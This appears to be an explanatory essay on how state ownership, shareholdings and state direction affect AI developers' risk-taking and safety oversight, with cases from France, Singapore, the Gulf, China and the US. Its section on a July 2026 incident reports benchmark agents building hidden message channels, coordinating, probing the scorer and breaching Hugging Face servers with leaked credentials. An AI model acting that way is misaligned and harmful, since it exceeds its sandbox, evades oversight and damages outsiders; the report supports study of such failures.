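# State Ownership, State Direction and the Safety Oversight of AI Developers

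## State ownership, state direction and the safety of AI developers

Governments own shares in some of the companies that build AI, finance others, and influence still more through contracts and licences. In 2026 the United States, whose leading developers grew with private funding, began to discuss taking shares in them too. Governments have long owned railways, power stations and airlines, and have often also run the inspectorates that policed them. The debate over whether public ownership makes industry safer is also old. The record of these industries is the closest thing to evidence on how carefully a state-owned AI developer would behave and how strictly its own government would oversee it. It is hard to know whether that record applies to AI.

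### The vocabulary

*State capitalism* is a market economy in which the state acts as owner, financier or director of major firms. Singapore is the stock example: its government holds most of the shares in the national airline through an investment company. (Marxist writers also applied the phrase to the Soviet Union, where planners rather than markets set output. That sense plays no part here.)

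A *state-owned enterprise*, such as the French railway company SNCF, is a firm that sells goods or services under the control of the state, which usually has a majority of the votes. A *controlling share* is a holding that lets its owner decide what the firm does. A holding with 51% of the votes qualifies, and smaller ones can too. The usual reference is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), a non-binding standard from an organisation of mostly rich countries. It counts a firm as state-owned if the state has most of the voting rights or equivalent control, such as the power to appoint most of the board or choose the chief executive. So a government with 30% of the shares controls the firm if it can also appoint most of the directors, but probably doesn't if it has no special rights.

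A *golden share* lets the state veto specified decisions regardless of the size of its financial stake. Whether it amounts to control depends on how much the veto covers. Ordinary regulation does not normally count as control under the OECD's definition, so a government does not become an AI developer's owner just because a safety law lets it forbid the release of a model.

*Dirigisme* is the French practice, strongest from 1945 to the 1980s, of steering a market economy through plans, credit, procurement and public firms. Its best-known product is the nuclear building programme, whose reactors came to supply close to 80% of the country's electricity. A *national champion* is a firm, public or private, that a government favours as the country's representative in an industry. One example was Aérospatiale, which the French state formed from smaller aircraft makers in 1970. A *regulator* is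 a public body that makes or enforces rules for firms it does not manage, as the European Union's AI Office does for the makers of large AI models.

A *state-backed developer* is an AI company in which a state body holds shares, or whose losses people expect a state to cover. A *state-steered developer* is an AI company whose choices a state directs through contracts, credit, licences or orders, whether or not it holds shares in the company. A company can be both.

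### What safety oversight consists of

*Safety oversight* means that a body outside the firm's management sets safety rules, inspects, tests, orders changes or stoppages, and penalises breaches. For developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), the practice is only a few years old, but its basic requirements have begun to settle. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules, proposals and voluntary commitments up to June 2026. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess what dangerous things a model can do, and take measures against them.

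The assessment consists mostly of testing. Before a model is released, testers check whether it could help a user make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Under most of the American state bills, they also check whether it might escape its developer's control. Who should do the testing is disputed. California asks developers only to disclose whether they used an outside tester, while Illinois requires them to use one. At the federal level, a government testing centre has voluntary agreements with five companies to examine their models before release.

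Nearly all the frameworks add security requirements, mainly to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Many also require incident reports. New York requires them within 72 hours, while California and the EU set deadlines based on the incident's severity.

California's law, in force for about a year, leaves much of the safety work to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

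The remaining oversight power, to delay or stop a release, is the one that burdens developers most. A 2024 California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The EU went further, and since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has had the power to demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider first.

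The United States has no such statute, but in June 2026 its government used export controls, which lawmakers wrote for other purposes, to cut off non-citizens' access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. The order forced both out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that regards the result as de facto licensing. Fable returned some weeks later with new restrictions on what it would do, as the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) noted in July. Also in June, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that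 they had not published it. They still had not by mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows why safety oversight is needed. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which a model must exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it broke in. The company launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each in its own isolated virtual computer without internet access. Many of the tasks were broken. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later mentioned in messages to one another.

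The test environment was not completely sealed, because agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal store. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave messages there for others by creating directories with long names. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, put the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents in under a week in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 10 July one agent posted working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had nothing to do with the test. By the next day hundreds of agents were uploading booby-trapped datasets to its servers, and about 700 took part in all.

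The agents were looking for information about the scoring program. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their score. The attack reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the agents downloaded four private code repositories. This is *external harm*, meaning damage to people other than a firm's owners, staff and customers.

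OpenAI had chances to prevent the breach. A team inside the company saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company has since estimated that the current version of that software would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

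The incident also shows the limits of oversight by invitation. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, took no fee, and praised the company's openness. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed seven questions with them, and kept the right to redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover whether the company's safeguards had been adequate. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to scare other developers away from such investigations had affected its judgments in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. In August, the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena, which does not depend on a developer's goodwill in this way.

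Authority over releases would have done little to prevent the break-in, because the model that drove the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. An overseer would have needed to know what was running inside the company in June and have the authority to switch it off.

### Risk-taking and enforcement

State ownership could change how much risk an AI developer takes, including which tests it skips, how fast it releases models, and whether it lets a suspicious run continue. It could also change how firmly the state polices the developer. People often conflate these two effects when they argue about state ownership.

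Suppose a government buys a controlling share in an AI developer and tells the managers to stop racing a rival and test every model for three extra months. Suppose also that the agency that inspects AI developers answers to the minister who made the purchase, and quietly stops inspecting this one. The purchase has made the developer safer but weakened oversight of it.

Something close to the reverse happened at OpenAI. In late June 2026 the US government was approving customers for GPT-5.6 one at a time. But less than two weeks later OpenAI was taking large risks inside the company, running a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the internal research model in hacking tests without its reasoning monitors. After the break-in the company paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI describes the pause as its own decision, so here risk-taking fell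 without an order from a regulator.

A state-owned firm with few fines in the historical record may have been careful, or it may have had a friendly inspector, and the number of fines alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Two rival predictions

The case for public ownership starts with the money and time that caution takes. OpenAI said its repairs after July came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company that depends on investors has to weigh such delays against its rivals' launches, and it bears the cost of the damage at Hugging Face only if somebody makes it pay. A government can fund a firm through years of losses. The outsiders harmed by an accident are mostly its own citizens, and it will probably pay for much of the damage whoever owns the firm. An owner can also act faster than a regulator. It can have a run stopped the same afternoon, without a statute or a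 hearing, and it can ask to see what the engineers see. State ownership can also shield managers from takeover and bankruptcy, as the OECD observes, so they may find it easier to accept delays.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a state able to afford caution will want it. Governments have aims besides safety, and some of them favor speed. CSIS describes the second Trump administration's policy as focused on winning the AI race, above all against China, and an owner with that goal would have reason to hurry even if it cared nothing about profit. The OECD lists state-owned firms' protection from bankruptcy as a problem because it removes a discipline on management. Economists use the term *soft budget constraint* for the expectation that someone else, usually the state, will cover a firm's losses. A firm with that expectation can afford to be reckless as easily as careful. It is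 also not obvious that the profit motive explains the July incident. The on-call staff who let the test continue misjudged an alert, and civil servants could have made the same mistake.

The opposing argument is that *role conflict* weakens enforcement. Role conflict arises when a government regulates a firm that it also owns, promotes or buys from. A fine on a wholly state-owned firm moves public money from one account to another. An order to halt a release lowers the value of the state's own shares and embarrasses the minister who bought them, and that minister's colleagues may decide the regulator's budget. Even without corruption, no order will be issued if each official prefers to raise the problem privately. The OECD, which is not hostile to state ownership, recognises that enforcement against state-controlled firms creates friction inside government.

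Governments also hesitate to act against private firms. California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill after heavy industry opposition, even though there was no public shareholding to protect. The prediction should therefore be that a government will be slower to act against a developer it owns than against a similar one it does not own. The export controls of June 2026 give a rough benchmark, since Washington used them on Anthropic, a privately owned company. If the prediction is right, the order would have come later, been milder or not come at all had the US Treasury held a third of Anthropic's shares.

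Both predictions can be true, because one is about the developer's conduct and the other is about the state's. If both are true, a state-owned developer would be careful as long as ministers wanted it to be, and little would restrain it once they changed their minds.

### Why France and Singapore

France and Singapore come up often in arguments about state ownership. They are sensible examples because both are rich market economies where private firms operate alongside public ones, which makes them more like the United States than the Soviet planned economy was. The two states also own industry in quite different ways.

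After 1945, the French state directed industry through its ministries. Governments drew up national plans that guided firms without binding them, and pushed small companies to merge into national champions. They also ran the railways, electricity, gas and the national airline. State engineers moved into the top jobs in industry. The state never owned more than a minority of French industry, and it gave up much of this system after 1983, but in sectors such as nuclear power, the officials who wanted a project built had close ties to those who judged whether it was safe. Singapore adopted *arm's-length ownership*, putting its shares into a holding company, Temasek, whose managers make decisions without instructions from ministers.

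The rival predictions apply differently to the two arrangements. In the French arrangement, a minister who wants caution can order it, which is the best case for a public owner, but role conflict is also at its worst. Singapore's arrangement puts some distance between the regulator and the shareholder, which should make enforcement easier. However, ministers give up direct control, and a holding company that has to earn a return may press its firms for profit much as a private investor would. An American shareholding in an AI developer could resemble either arrangement, depending mainly on who votes the shares.

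## The ways a state can own or direct an AI developer

A government can exercise power over an AI developer by holding voting shares, lending it money, supplying its computers, buying its models or giving it orders. Some of these methods work faster than a shareholder vote. The arrangements can be compared by asking who appoints the board, who can veto the release of a model, who bears the losses, and who sees the safety information, meaning test results, incident reports and the records of training runs that never become products.

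The table is ordered from full ownership to no ownership. It gives the usual answers, but a contract, company charter or statute can change any of them.

| Form | Who appoints the board | Who can veto a release | Who bears losses | What safety information the state sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ownership | The state | The state | The state | Anything it asks for |
| Controlling stake | Mostly the state | The state, through its directors | All shareholders, in proportion | Whatever its directors see |
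| Minority stake | Mostly other shareholders | Not the state, unless it has special rights | All shareholders, in proportion | What the company publishes, and more if the state has a director |
| Golden share | Mostly other shareholders | The state, if the share's terms cover releases | Other shareholders | Whatever the share's terms grant |
| Directed credit and computing power | Shareholders | Not the state, though it can refuse further support | Shareholders first, then the state as lender | Whatever the terms of support require |
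| Procurement | Shareholders | The state, for its own purchases only | Shareholders | Whatever the contract requires |
| Legal command | Shareholders | The state, within the law it uses | Shareholders, including the cost of obeying | Whatever officials may lawfully demand |

The column on losses covers only the money that owners and lenders have put in. Shareholders have limited liability, so even a sole owner can lose its investment but does not normally have to pay the company's debts. In every row, if an AI developer caused external harm worth more than all its assets, the victims or whichever government stepped in would bear the remaining cost.

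The size of a state's stake in a developer is also a poor guide to how much the state knows about its models. Directors generally owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so a civil servant on the board may not be free to share test results with the ministry. A government with 10% of the shares can easily know less about a model than a regulator with statutory powers to inspect it, such as the EU's AI Office, which owns no shares.

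Computing power gives a state leverage because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for months. Whoever controls the chips, the electricity or the loans that pay for them can decide which companies can train one. French ministries used their control of bank credit in much the same way after the Second World War. In April 2025 India's government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it the use of about 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for six months. The leverage is strongest before training ends, because afterwards a state that dislikes the model can only threaten to refuse the developer's next request for resources.

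Legal command is at the bottom of the table because it does not change who owns the developer, but it can be the most forceful method listed. The US government owned no shares in Anthropic when it issued the export order of June 2026. Even a request was enough to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026).

### Who holds what

Abu Dhabi has the clearest case of full ownership. The Technology Innovation Institute, which has published the Falcon language models since 2023, is a research arm of the emirate's government and has no outside shareholders. G42, the emirate's best-known AI company, is harder to classify. Mubadala, a state investment fund, owns part of it, and so does Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the national security adviser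 of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. His position is probably a better guide to who could stop a release than any list of shareholders.

Abu Dhabi also invests abroad, and its technology fund MGX took part in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. Though the foreign state's holding was small, it technically made OpenAI a state-backed developer well before the US government discussed taking any shares.

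Saudi Arabia's Humain appears to have a controlling state shareholder and a large partner. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched it in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models. On 1 November 2026 the fund and the oil company Aramco announced in a joint statement that Aramco had acquired 49% of Humain and the fund had kept 51% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus computing and AI assets, and plans to use Humain's services across its industrial operations (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026).

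But the Saudi state and the same fund own more than 97% of Aramco, so private investors indirectly hold little more than 1% of Humain. One government controls both shareholders, bears nearly all the losses and could see any test result it asked for. Humain therefore belongs in the top row of the table, despite the 51% figure.

In China the state usually owns much less. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) used annual reports, company websites and government announcements to find the state's shareholdings in the 15 companies that the science ministry named as AI national champions between 2017 and 2019. In December 2024 the state's average holding was 6.17%. Ten of the companies had no state equity, and the state's 41.6% stake in Hikvision, a surveillance-camera maker, accounted for nearly half of that average. The state also held 23.72%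 of Yitu, 13.43% of Ping An, 13.25% of iFlytek and 0.56% of Qihoo 360.

Cheng and Lim conclude that the Chinese state is mostly a non-controlling investor in private AI firms. The numbers support this, but the paper is inconsistent about what counts as control. It describes Hikvision as majority state-owned, although the state's stake is 41.6%. A footnote also lists iFlytek and Ping An as controlled by state-backed shareholders, while the main text treats the state as a non-controlling investor in both.

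A small shareholding can give the state a seat on a committee that advises a company's board. At iFlytek, which makes speech software, a subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of the shares, later diluted to about 12%. The subsidiary promised not to buy more without the consent of the controlling shareholders. In return, it could nominate a director to a new strategy committee, which advises the board on major investments and research priorities. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a state investor with 5.29% of the shares sits on the equivalent committee, and the company reported that it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions in 2024. Such a seat lets the state see a company's plans and object early, though it carries no formal veto.

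Some Chinese golden shares do carry a veto. A state body typically buys about 1% of a company and receives the right to block certain decisions, such as executive appointments or the direction of investment. The Chinese Communist Party first proposed such shares in 2013 for media companies. A fund controlled by the internet regulator has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, which makes the regulator an indirect shareholder in businesses it regulates. The 6.17% average would miss a golden share in a subsidiary, because Cheng and Lim counted shares in the listed parent company wherever there was one. Both Alibaba Cloud and Tencent appear in their figures with zero.

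The paper also gives reasons for the low percentages. Managers need to move quickly, and a company without an obvious state owner attracts less suspicion from foreign governments, especially the American government. If so, the percentage is chosen partly to reassure the people who use it to measure state control, which makes it a worse measure. The state can also influence companies in other ways. Some founders, including Tencent's Pony Ma and Baidu's Robin Li, have held seats in national political bodies, and local governments steer research with subsidies, tax relief and land. Many of these companies are better described as state-steered than as state-backed.

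The ministry's list is old for this industry. It includes a tutoring company but leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known makers of language models. A state AI fund has reportedly bought stakes in both model makers, but the size and terms of those stakes are unconfirmed. Neither company can therefore be placed on the scale with confidence, and the average for the older champions is not much of a guide to them.

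France holds a minority stake in Mistral, its leading AI developer, through the public investment bank Bpifrance. Bpifrance was among the existing investors that joined Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. Mistral's announcement didn't give the size of Bpifrance's stake, but the largest new investor, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, ended up with about 11%. Bpifrance is one of many investors, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it can appoint the board or block a model's release. French ministers also supported Mistral during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which did not depend on the state's voting rights as a shareholder.

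The United States came to shareholding late, and its best-documented stake in the AI supply chain is in Intel, which makes chips rather than models. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, using grants that Intel was already due to receive. Intel's announcement described the holding as passive. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote as the board recommended, with limited exceptions.

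Other deals followed, and by June 2026 the US government had made direct investments in at least 10 companies, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The companies included miners and quantum computing firms, and the government often took shares in return for money that Congress had meant to give without taking a stake, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) pointed out.

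### The American proposals of 2026

The idea of extending this policy to AI developers seems to have come from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He suggested it to President Trump in early 2025, according to people who spoke anonymously to NOTUS, and raised it again with senior officials in the weeks before June 2026. The discussions were about companies voluntarily giving up shares, with the returns perhaps going to households as a dividend. Anthropic was not taking part in them.

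Trump publicly took up the idea in early June, when he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies and described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" (quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Axios attributed his interest to a desire for profit. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for such an arrangement. The government could exchange unpaid grants for shares in Intel, but it had nothing comparable to offer OpenAI.

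On 2 July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. OpenAI had also proposed that other American AI companies do the same, although it was unclear whether they would agree. At the $852 billion valuation given in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), the stake would have been worth about $43 billion. BNN Bloomberg noted that the deal could help OpenAI's relations with an administration that was increasingly active in regulating AI.

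On its own, a 5% stake in OpenAI would give Washington very little say over the company's models. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. A committee of the foundation's board can require safety measures, including halting a release. Microsoft held slightly more, about 27%, but had none of these powers. A government with 5% would also lack them unless it negotiated special rights.

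Senator Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, published on 18 June, would make every AI company that sells more than $200 million a year pay a one-time tax of half its stock. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI first. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could use them "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

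The government would also have equal representation on each company's board, according to Bloomberg coverage cited in Yang's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*. NOTUS described a 50% stake as effectively bringing the companies under federal control, which is a slight overstatement. With half the votes and half the board, the commission could block almost any decision but could not force one through if the other half opposed it. That would be enough to veto releases, but it might not be enough to make a company spend a year on safety research.

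The fund's finances are shakier. Sanders's office valued it at $7 trillion and promised an initial annual payment of more than $1,000 to every American, or about $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms were not profitable. The office also said that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share values fell. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares. A commission that had promised households a yearly payment would therefore have some reason to care about such a fall.

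The bill would forbid using the fund to bail out AI companies, though a later Congress could still find the money elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that the administration had rejected a federal backstop for the industry in November 2025, after remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer. NOTUS suggested that a public stake would strengthen the government's incentive to offer a backstop. Critics objected as soon as the talks became public that a stake would also make the government a shareholder in companies it regulates.

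Support for a large public stake crossed party lines. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also called for 50% and dismissed anything smaller as "tip money". But Republicans controlled Congress, and Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law. By early December 2026 the bill had not passed, and no agreement between the administration and an AI developer had been reported.

### Renault, US Steel and Anthropic

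It is tempting to read a state's influence off its percentage. Three cases show what goes wrong.

The French state owned about 15% of the carmaker Renault at the start of 2015. The Florange law, passed the year before, gave double votes to shares held for at least two years, unless shareholders rejected this by a two-thirds vote. Renault's board wanted to keep one vote per share. Shortly before the shareholders' meeting in April, Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, had the state buy another 4.73% of the company, raising its stake to 19.74%. The board's resolution won about 60% of the votes, less than the two-thirds it needed, so the state defeated the management of a large private company with less than a fifth of its shares.

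The French state later gave up some of the voting power it had won at Renault. The Japanese carmaker Nissan owned 15% of Renault but had no votes, because Renault in turn owned 43% of Nissan, and Nissan objected strongly to the state's growing influence. In December 2015 the government agreed to cap its votes at 17.9% for most ordinary decisions, or slightly higher if turnout was unusually large. The following April a majority of shareholders, including the state, voted against the pay of the chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, but the vote was only advisory and the board paid him anyway. Within about a year, the state had gone from blocking a resolution to failing to change the chief executive's pay, although its percentage of the shares barely changed after the purchase.

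The American government has substantial control over US Steel without an economic stake in it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, it acquired all the ordinary shares, and the government received a single golden share. Under the terms of that share, the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, cut its promised investments, shift production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants early. The president can also appoint one director. In September the company planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the commerce secretary warned that the president would use the golden share, and the company reversed its decision.

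A state with no money in the business had changed how managers ran a plant, but its power covers only the decisions on an agreed list. The list that the companies published covers jobs, plants and investment, but not accident prevention. When an explosion at the company's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers in August 2025, the ordinary safety agencies were responsible for the investigation. A golden share in an AI developer would be useful for safety if its terms covered decisions such as releasing a model or continuing a training run, but not if they protected only data-centre jobs.

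A state can also put pressure on an AI developer without owning shares in it, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company's products out of military contractors' work as well as the Pentagon's own. The designation therefore put pressure on Anthropic's other customers, which cancelling the contract would not have done.

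Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Developers also need that ability to correct a model that behaves dangerously, so the reasoning could matter well beyond this contract.

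The Pentagon was able to put heavy pressure on Anthropic without owning shares, but it could not replace the company's directors, and it got a long court fight instead of quick agreement. A controlling shareholder could have changed the company's terms at a board meeting. The designation also punished Anthropic for refusing the government's terms on use, and it did not make any model safer. A place on the scale therefore measures only the strength of a state's control, not its concern for safety.

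### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke named this pattern in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. They think Washington is unlikely to take over the frontier AI companies and run them as a single project, as it ran the making of the atomic bomb, though many people expect it to. They cite legal, political and practical obstacles, including the industry's size, the amount of private money in it and its entanglement with the rest of the economy. They expect the government to increase its control step by step, combining whatever policy tools its national security concerns seem to require, and to nationalize the companies fully only as a last resort. In this process, which they call *soft nationalization*, a company keeps its owners while officials make more and more of the important decisions.

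Within a few months in 2026, the US government used a procurement label, an export order and an informal request against two private companies. An American developer can evidently become state-steered even when the government owns none of it.

The term can be too broad, as Cheng and Katzke partly concede when they write that the line between regulation and nationalization will blur. If every new tool counts as a step towards nationalization, a law requiring incident reports belongs to the same process as an order to hand over a model, although most people would call only the order a takeover. The four questions help to distinguish them. A duty to report incidents changes only who sees the safety information. Customer-by-customer approval, of the kind OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, also gives officials a veto over a release, which is a large part of what an owner could do.

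Even then, the government's position differs from an owner's. Washington lifted its curbs on Anthropic's models on 30 June, the same month it imposed them, whereas a shareholding lasts until the holder sells it. Officials who order a model held back also have no financial stake in its sales.

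## How state backing changes risk-taking

When a state takes a share in an AI developer, or lets people think it will back one, it changes who pays and who is blamed if a release goes badly. Managers have less reason to avoid losses they expect the treasury to cover, but ministers who expect to answer for a failure in parliament have more reason to appoint cautious managers. Economists have found opposite net effects in ordinary firms and in banks.

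### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint in 1976. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes the help that managers count on, which can take the form of subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. Kornai argued that the more probable managers think outside help is, the softer the constraint, so a firm can have a soft budget constraint even in a year when it receives no help.

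Kornai's examples came from Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, but he saw symptoms of the same syndrome in mixed economies. Decades later, in *The soft budget constraint*, Kornai (2014) objected to economists who applied the term only to loss-making socialist firms. He also held that a single bailout does not create the syndrome. That fits his stress on expectations, since a rescue nobody expected can't have influenced the decisions that made it necessary.

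A subsidy differs from a soft budget constraint, though it can turn into one. If a government pays a developer $1 billion a year to build a model in the national language and will not pay more under any circumstances, the developer still goes bankrupt if it overspends, so its budget constraint is hard. The constraint becomes soft if the government raises the payment whenever the developer's losses grow.

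Limited liability also differs from a soft budget constraint, because it protects the shareholders but lets the firm fail. Under a soft budget constraint the firm survives, usually with the same managers.

Suppose a developer can either test a model fully and earn a certain 100, or skip some tests and release it early. The early release is equally likely to earn 220, because the developer beats its rivals, or lose 60, because the model misbehaves and customers leave. Its average profit is half of 220 minus half of 60, or 80, so a firm that cares only about average profit will test fully.

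Now let the state cover a share *b* of any loss. The firm loses only 60(1 − *b*) when things go wrong, so the hasty release is worth

110 − 30(1 − *b*) = 80 + 30*b*

This is more than 100 once *b* exceeds two-thirds. If the state covers three-quarters of the loss, the hasty release is worth 102.5 to the firm, so it skips the tests. Counting the state's share of the loss, the release is still worth 80. The arithmetic is the same if *b* is the probability that managers assign to a full rescue, so state backing can have this effect even if the government has promised nothing.

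When the state owns a developer outright, it gets all the profit and bears all the losses. A minister who added up every public account would therefore compare 80 with 100 and choose caution, whatever the value of *b*. The soft budget constraint affects risk-taking only if nobody does this calculation. In practice, managers run the firm and watch its accounts, where a rescue looks like income.

Now suppose that if the hasty release fails, it also does 1,000 of harm to people outside the firm, say because criminals use the model to shut down hospitals. Counting everyone's losses, the hasty release is now worth 110 − 530, or −420. But a private firm whose assets are worth 60 has already lost everything on the failed release, so the hospitals could sue it but would collect nothing.

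| Who is choosing | What it loses if the release fails | Value of the hasty release | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private firm with assets of 60 | 60 | 80 | Careful |
| The same firm, with the state covering three-quarters of its loss | 15 | 102.5 | Hasty |
| Firm rich enough to pay for all the damage, and liable for it | 1,060 | −420 | Careful |
| Government that owns the firm and compensates the victims | 1,060 | −420 | Careful |

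The small private firm makes the right choice here, but by a margin of only 20 and for reasons unrelated to hospitals. If success paid 270 instead of 220, the hasty release would be worth 105 to the firm, and it would go ahead even though the release would leave everyone together worse off by an average of 395. The private firm's loss is therefore also capped, and state backing lowers the cap further. For a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the cap is very high, and limited liability would distort its choices only where the possible harm was enormous.

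The government in the last row bears the 1,000 because it runs the hospitals or feels obliged to help them, not because it owns the developer's shares. This makes the government careful only if someone in it takes the harm into account before the release and the harm happens at home. If a state-owned developer's model shut down hospitals abroad, the government would not bear the 1,000 unless another country could make it pay.

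### Blame

Officials do not keep the profits of the firms they oversee. If a risky project succeeds, the minister may get a good headline and the manager a modest bonus. If it fails, there may be an inquiry, and both can lose their jobs. Suppose that, for the manager, a successful hasty release is worth 5 more than a careful one, and a failed one is worth 40 less. At even odds, the hasty release is worth 17.5 less to the manager than the careful one, so the manager will refuse it even though success would earn the firm 220. Covering the firm's losses does not change this calculation, because the treasury cannot restore the manager's reputation.

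This pushes a state-owned firm towards caution, but only about failures that people will notice and trace back to a decision. The effect also depends on what counts as failure. A government that has promised to win a race with China may blame the firm's managers for being three months late, and fear of that blame gives them a reason to skip safety tests.

*Corporate Risk-Taking in Privatized Firms* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2011) argues that politicians, for electoral reasons, want steady jobs and wages in the firms they control, so they steer those firms away from projects that might end in layoffs. They also tend to appoint managers who are good at dealing with politicians but not necessarily at judging risky investments. The paper treats the resulting caution as a fault, on the view that risk-taking drives growth, but someone worried about dangerous AI might welcome it.

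### Privatised firms

Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar tested the argument on firms that governments had fully or partly sold. The first version of their study covered 190 firms privatised in 36 countries between 1980 and 2004. The published version, *The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking* (2013), covered 381 firms in 57 countries and found an effect in the same direction.

The earlier version measured risk by how much a firm's return on assets (operating profit divided by the value of everything it owns) varied over four years. A firm that earned 5%, 6%, 5% and 6% would have a volatility of about 0.6 percentage points, while the sample average was 3.3 points. The earlier version then compared firms with larger and smaller state holdings, allowing for size, debt, growth, profitability, industry, country and year.

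Companies with more state ownership had steadier profits. As the state's holding rose from 13% to 65%, predicted volatility fell from 4.1 points to 2.6. (The paper reports this as a 58% decrease, but by its own figures the fall is 37%.) Volatility was 2.4 points where the government kept more than half the shares and 3.9 where it did not. It was also lower at companies with a current or former politician on the board, at 2.2 points compared with 3.6 at those without. Volatility rose by about a fifth as foreign owners' holding increased from 10% to 29%.

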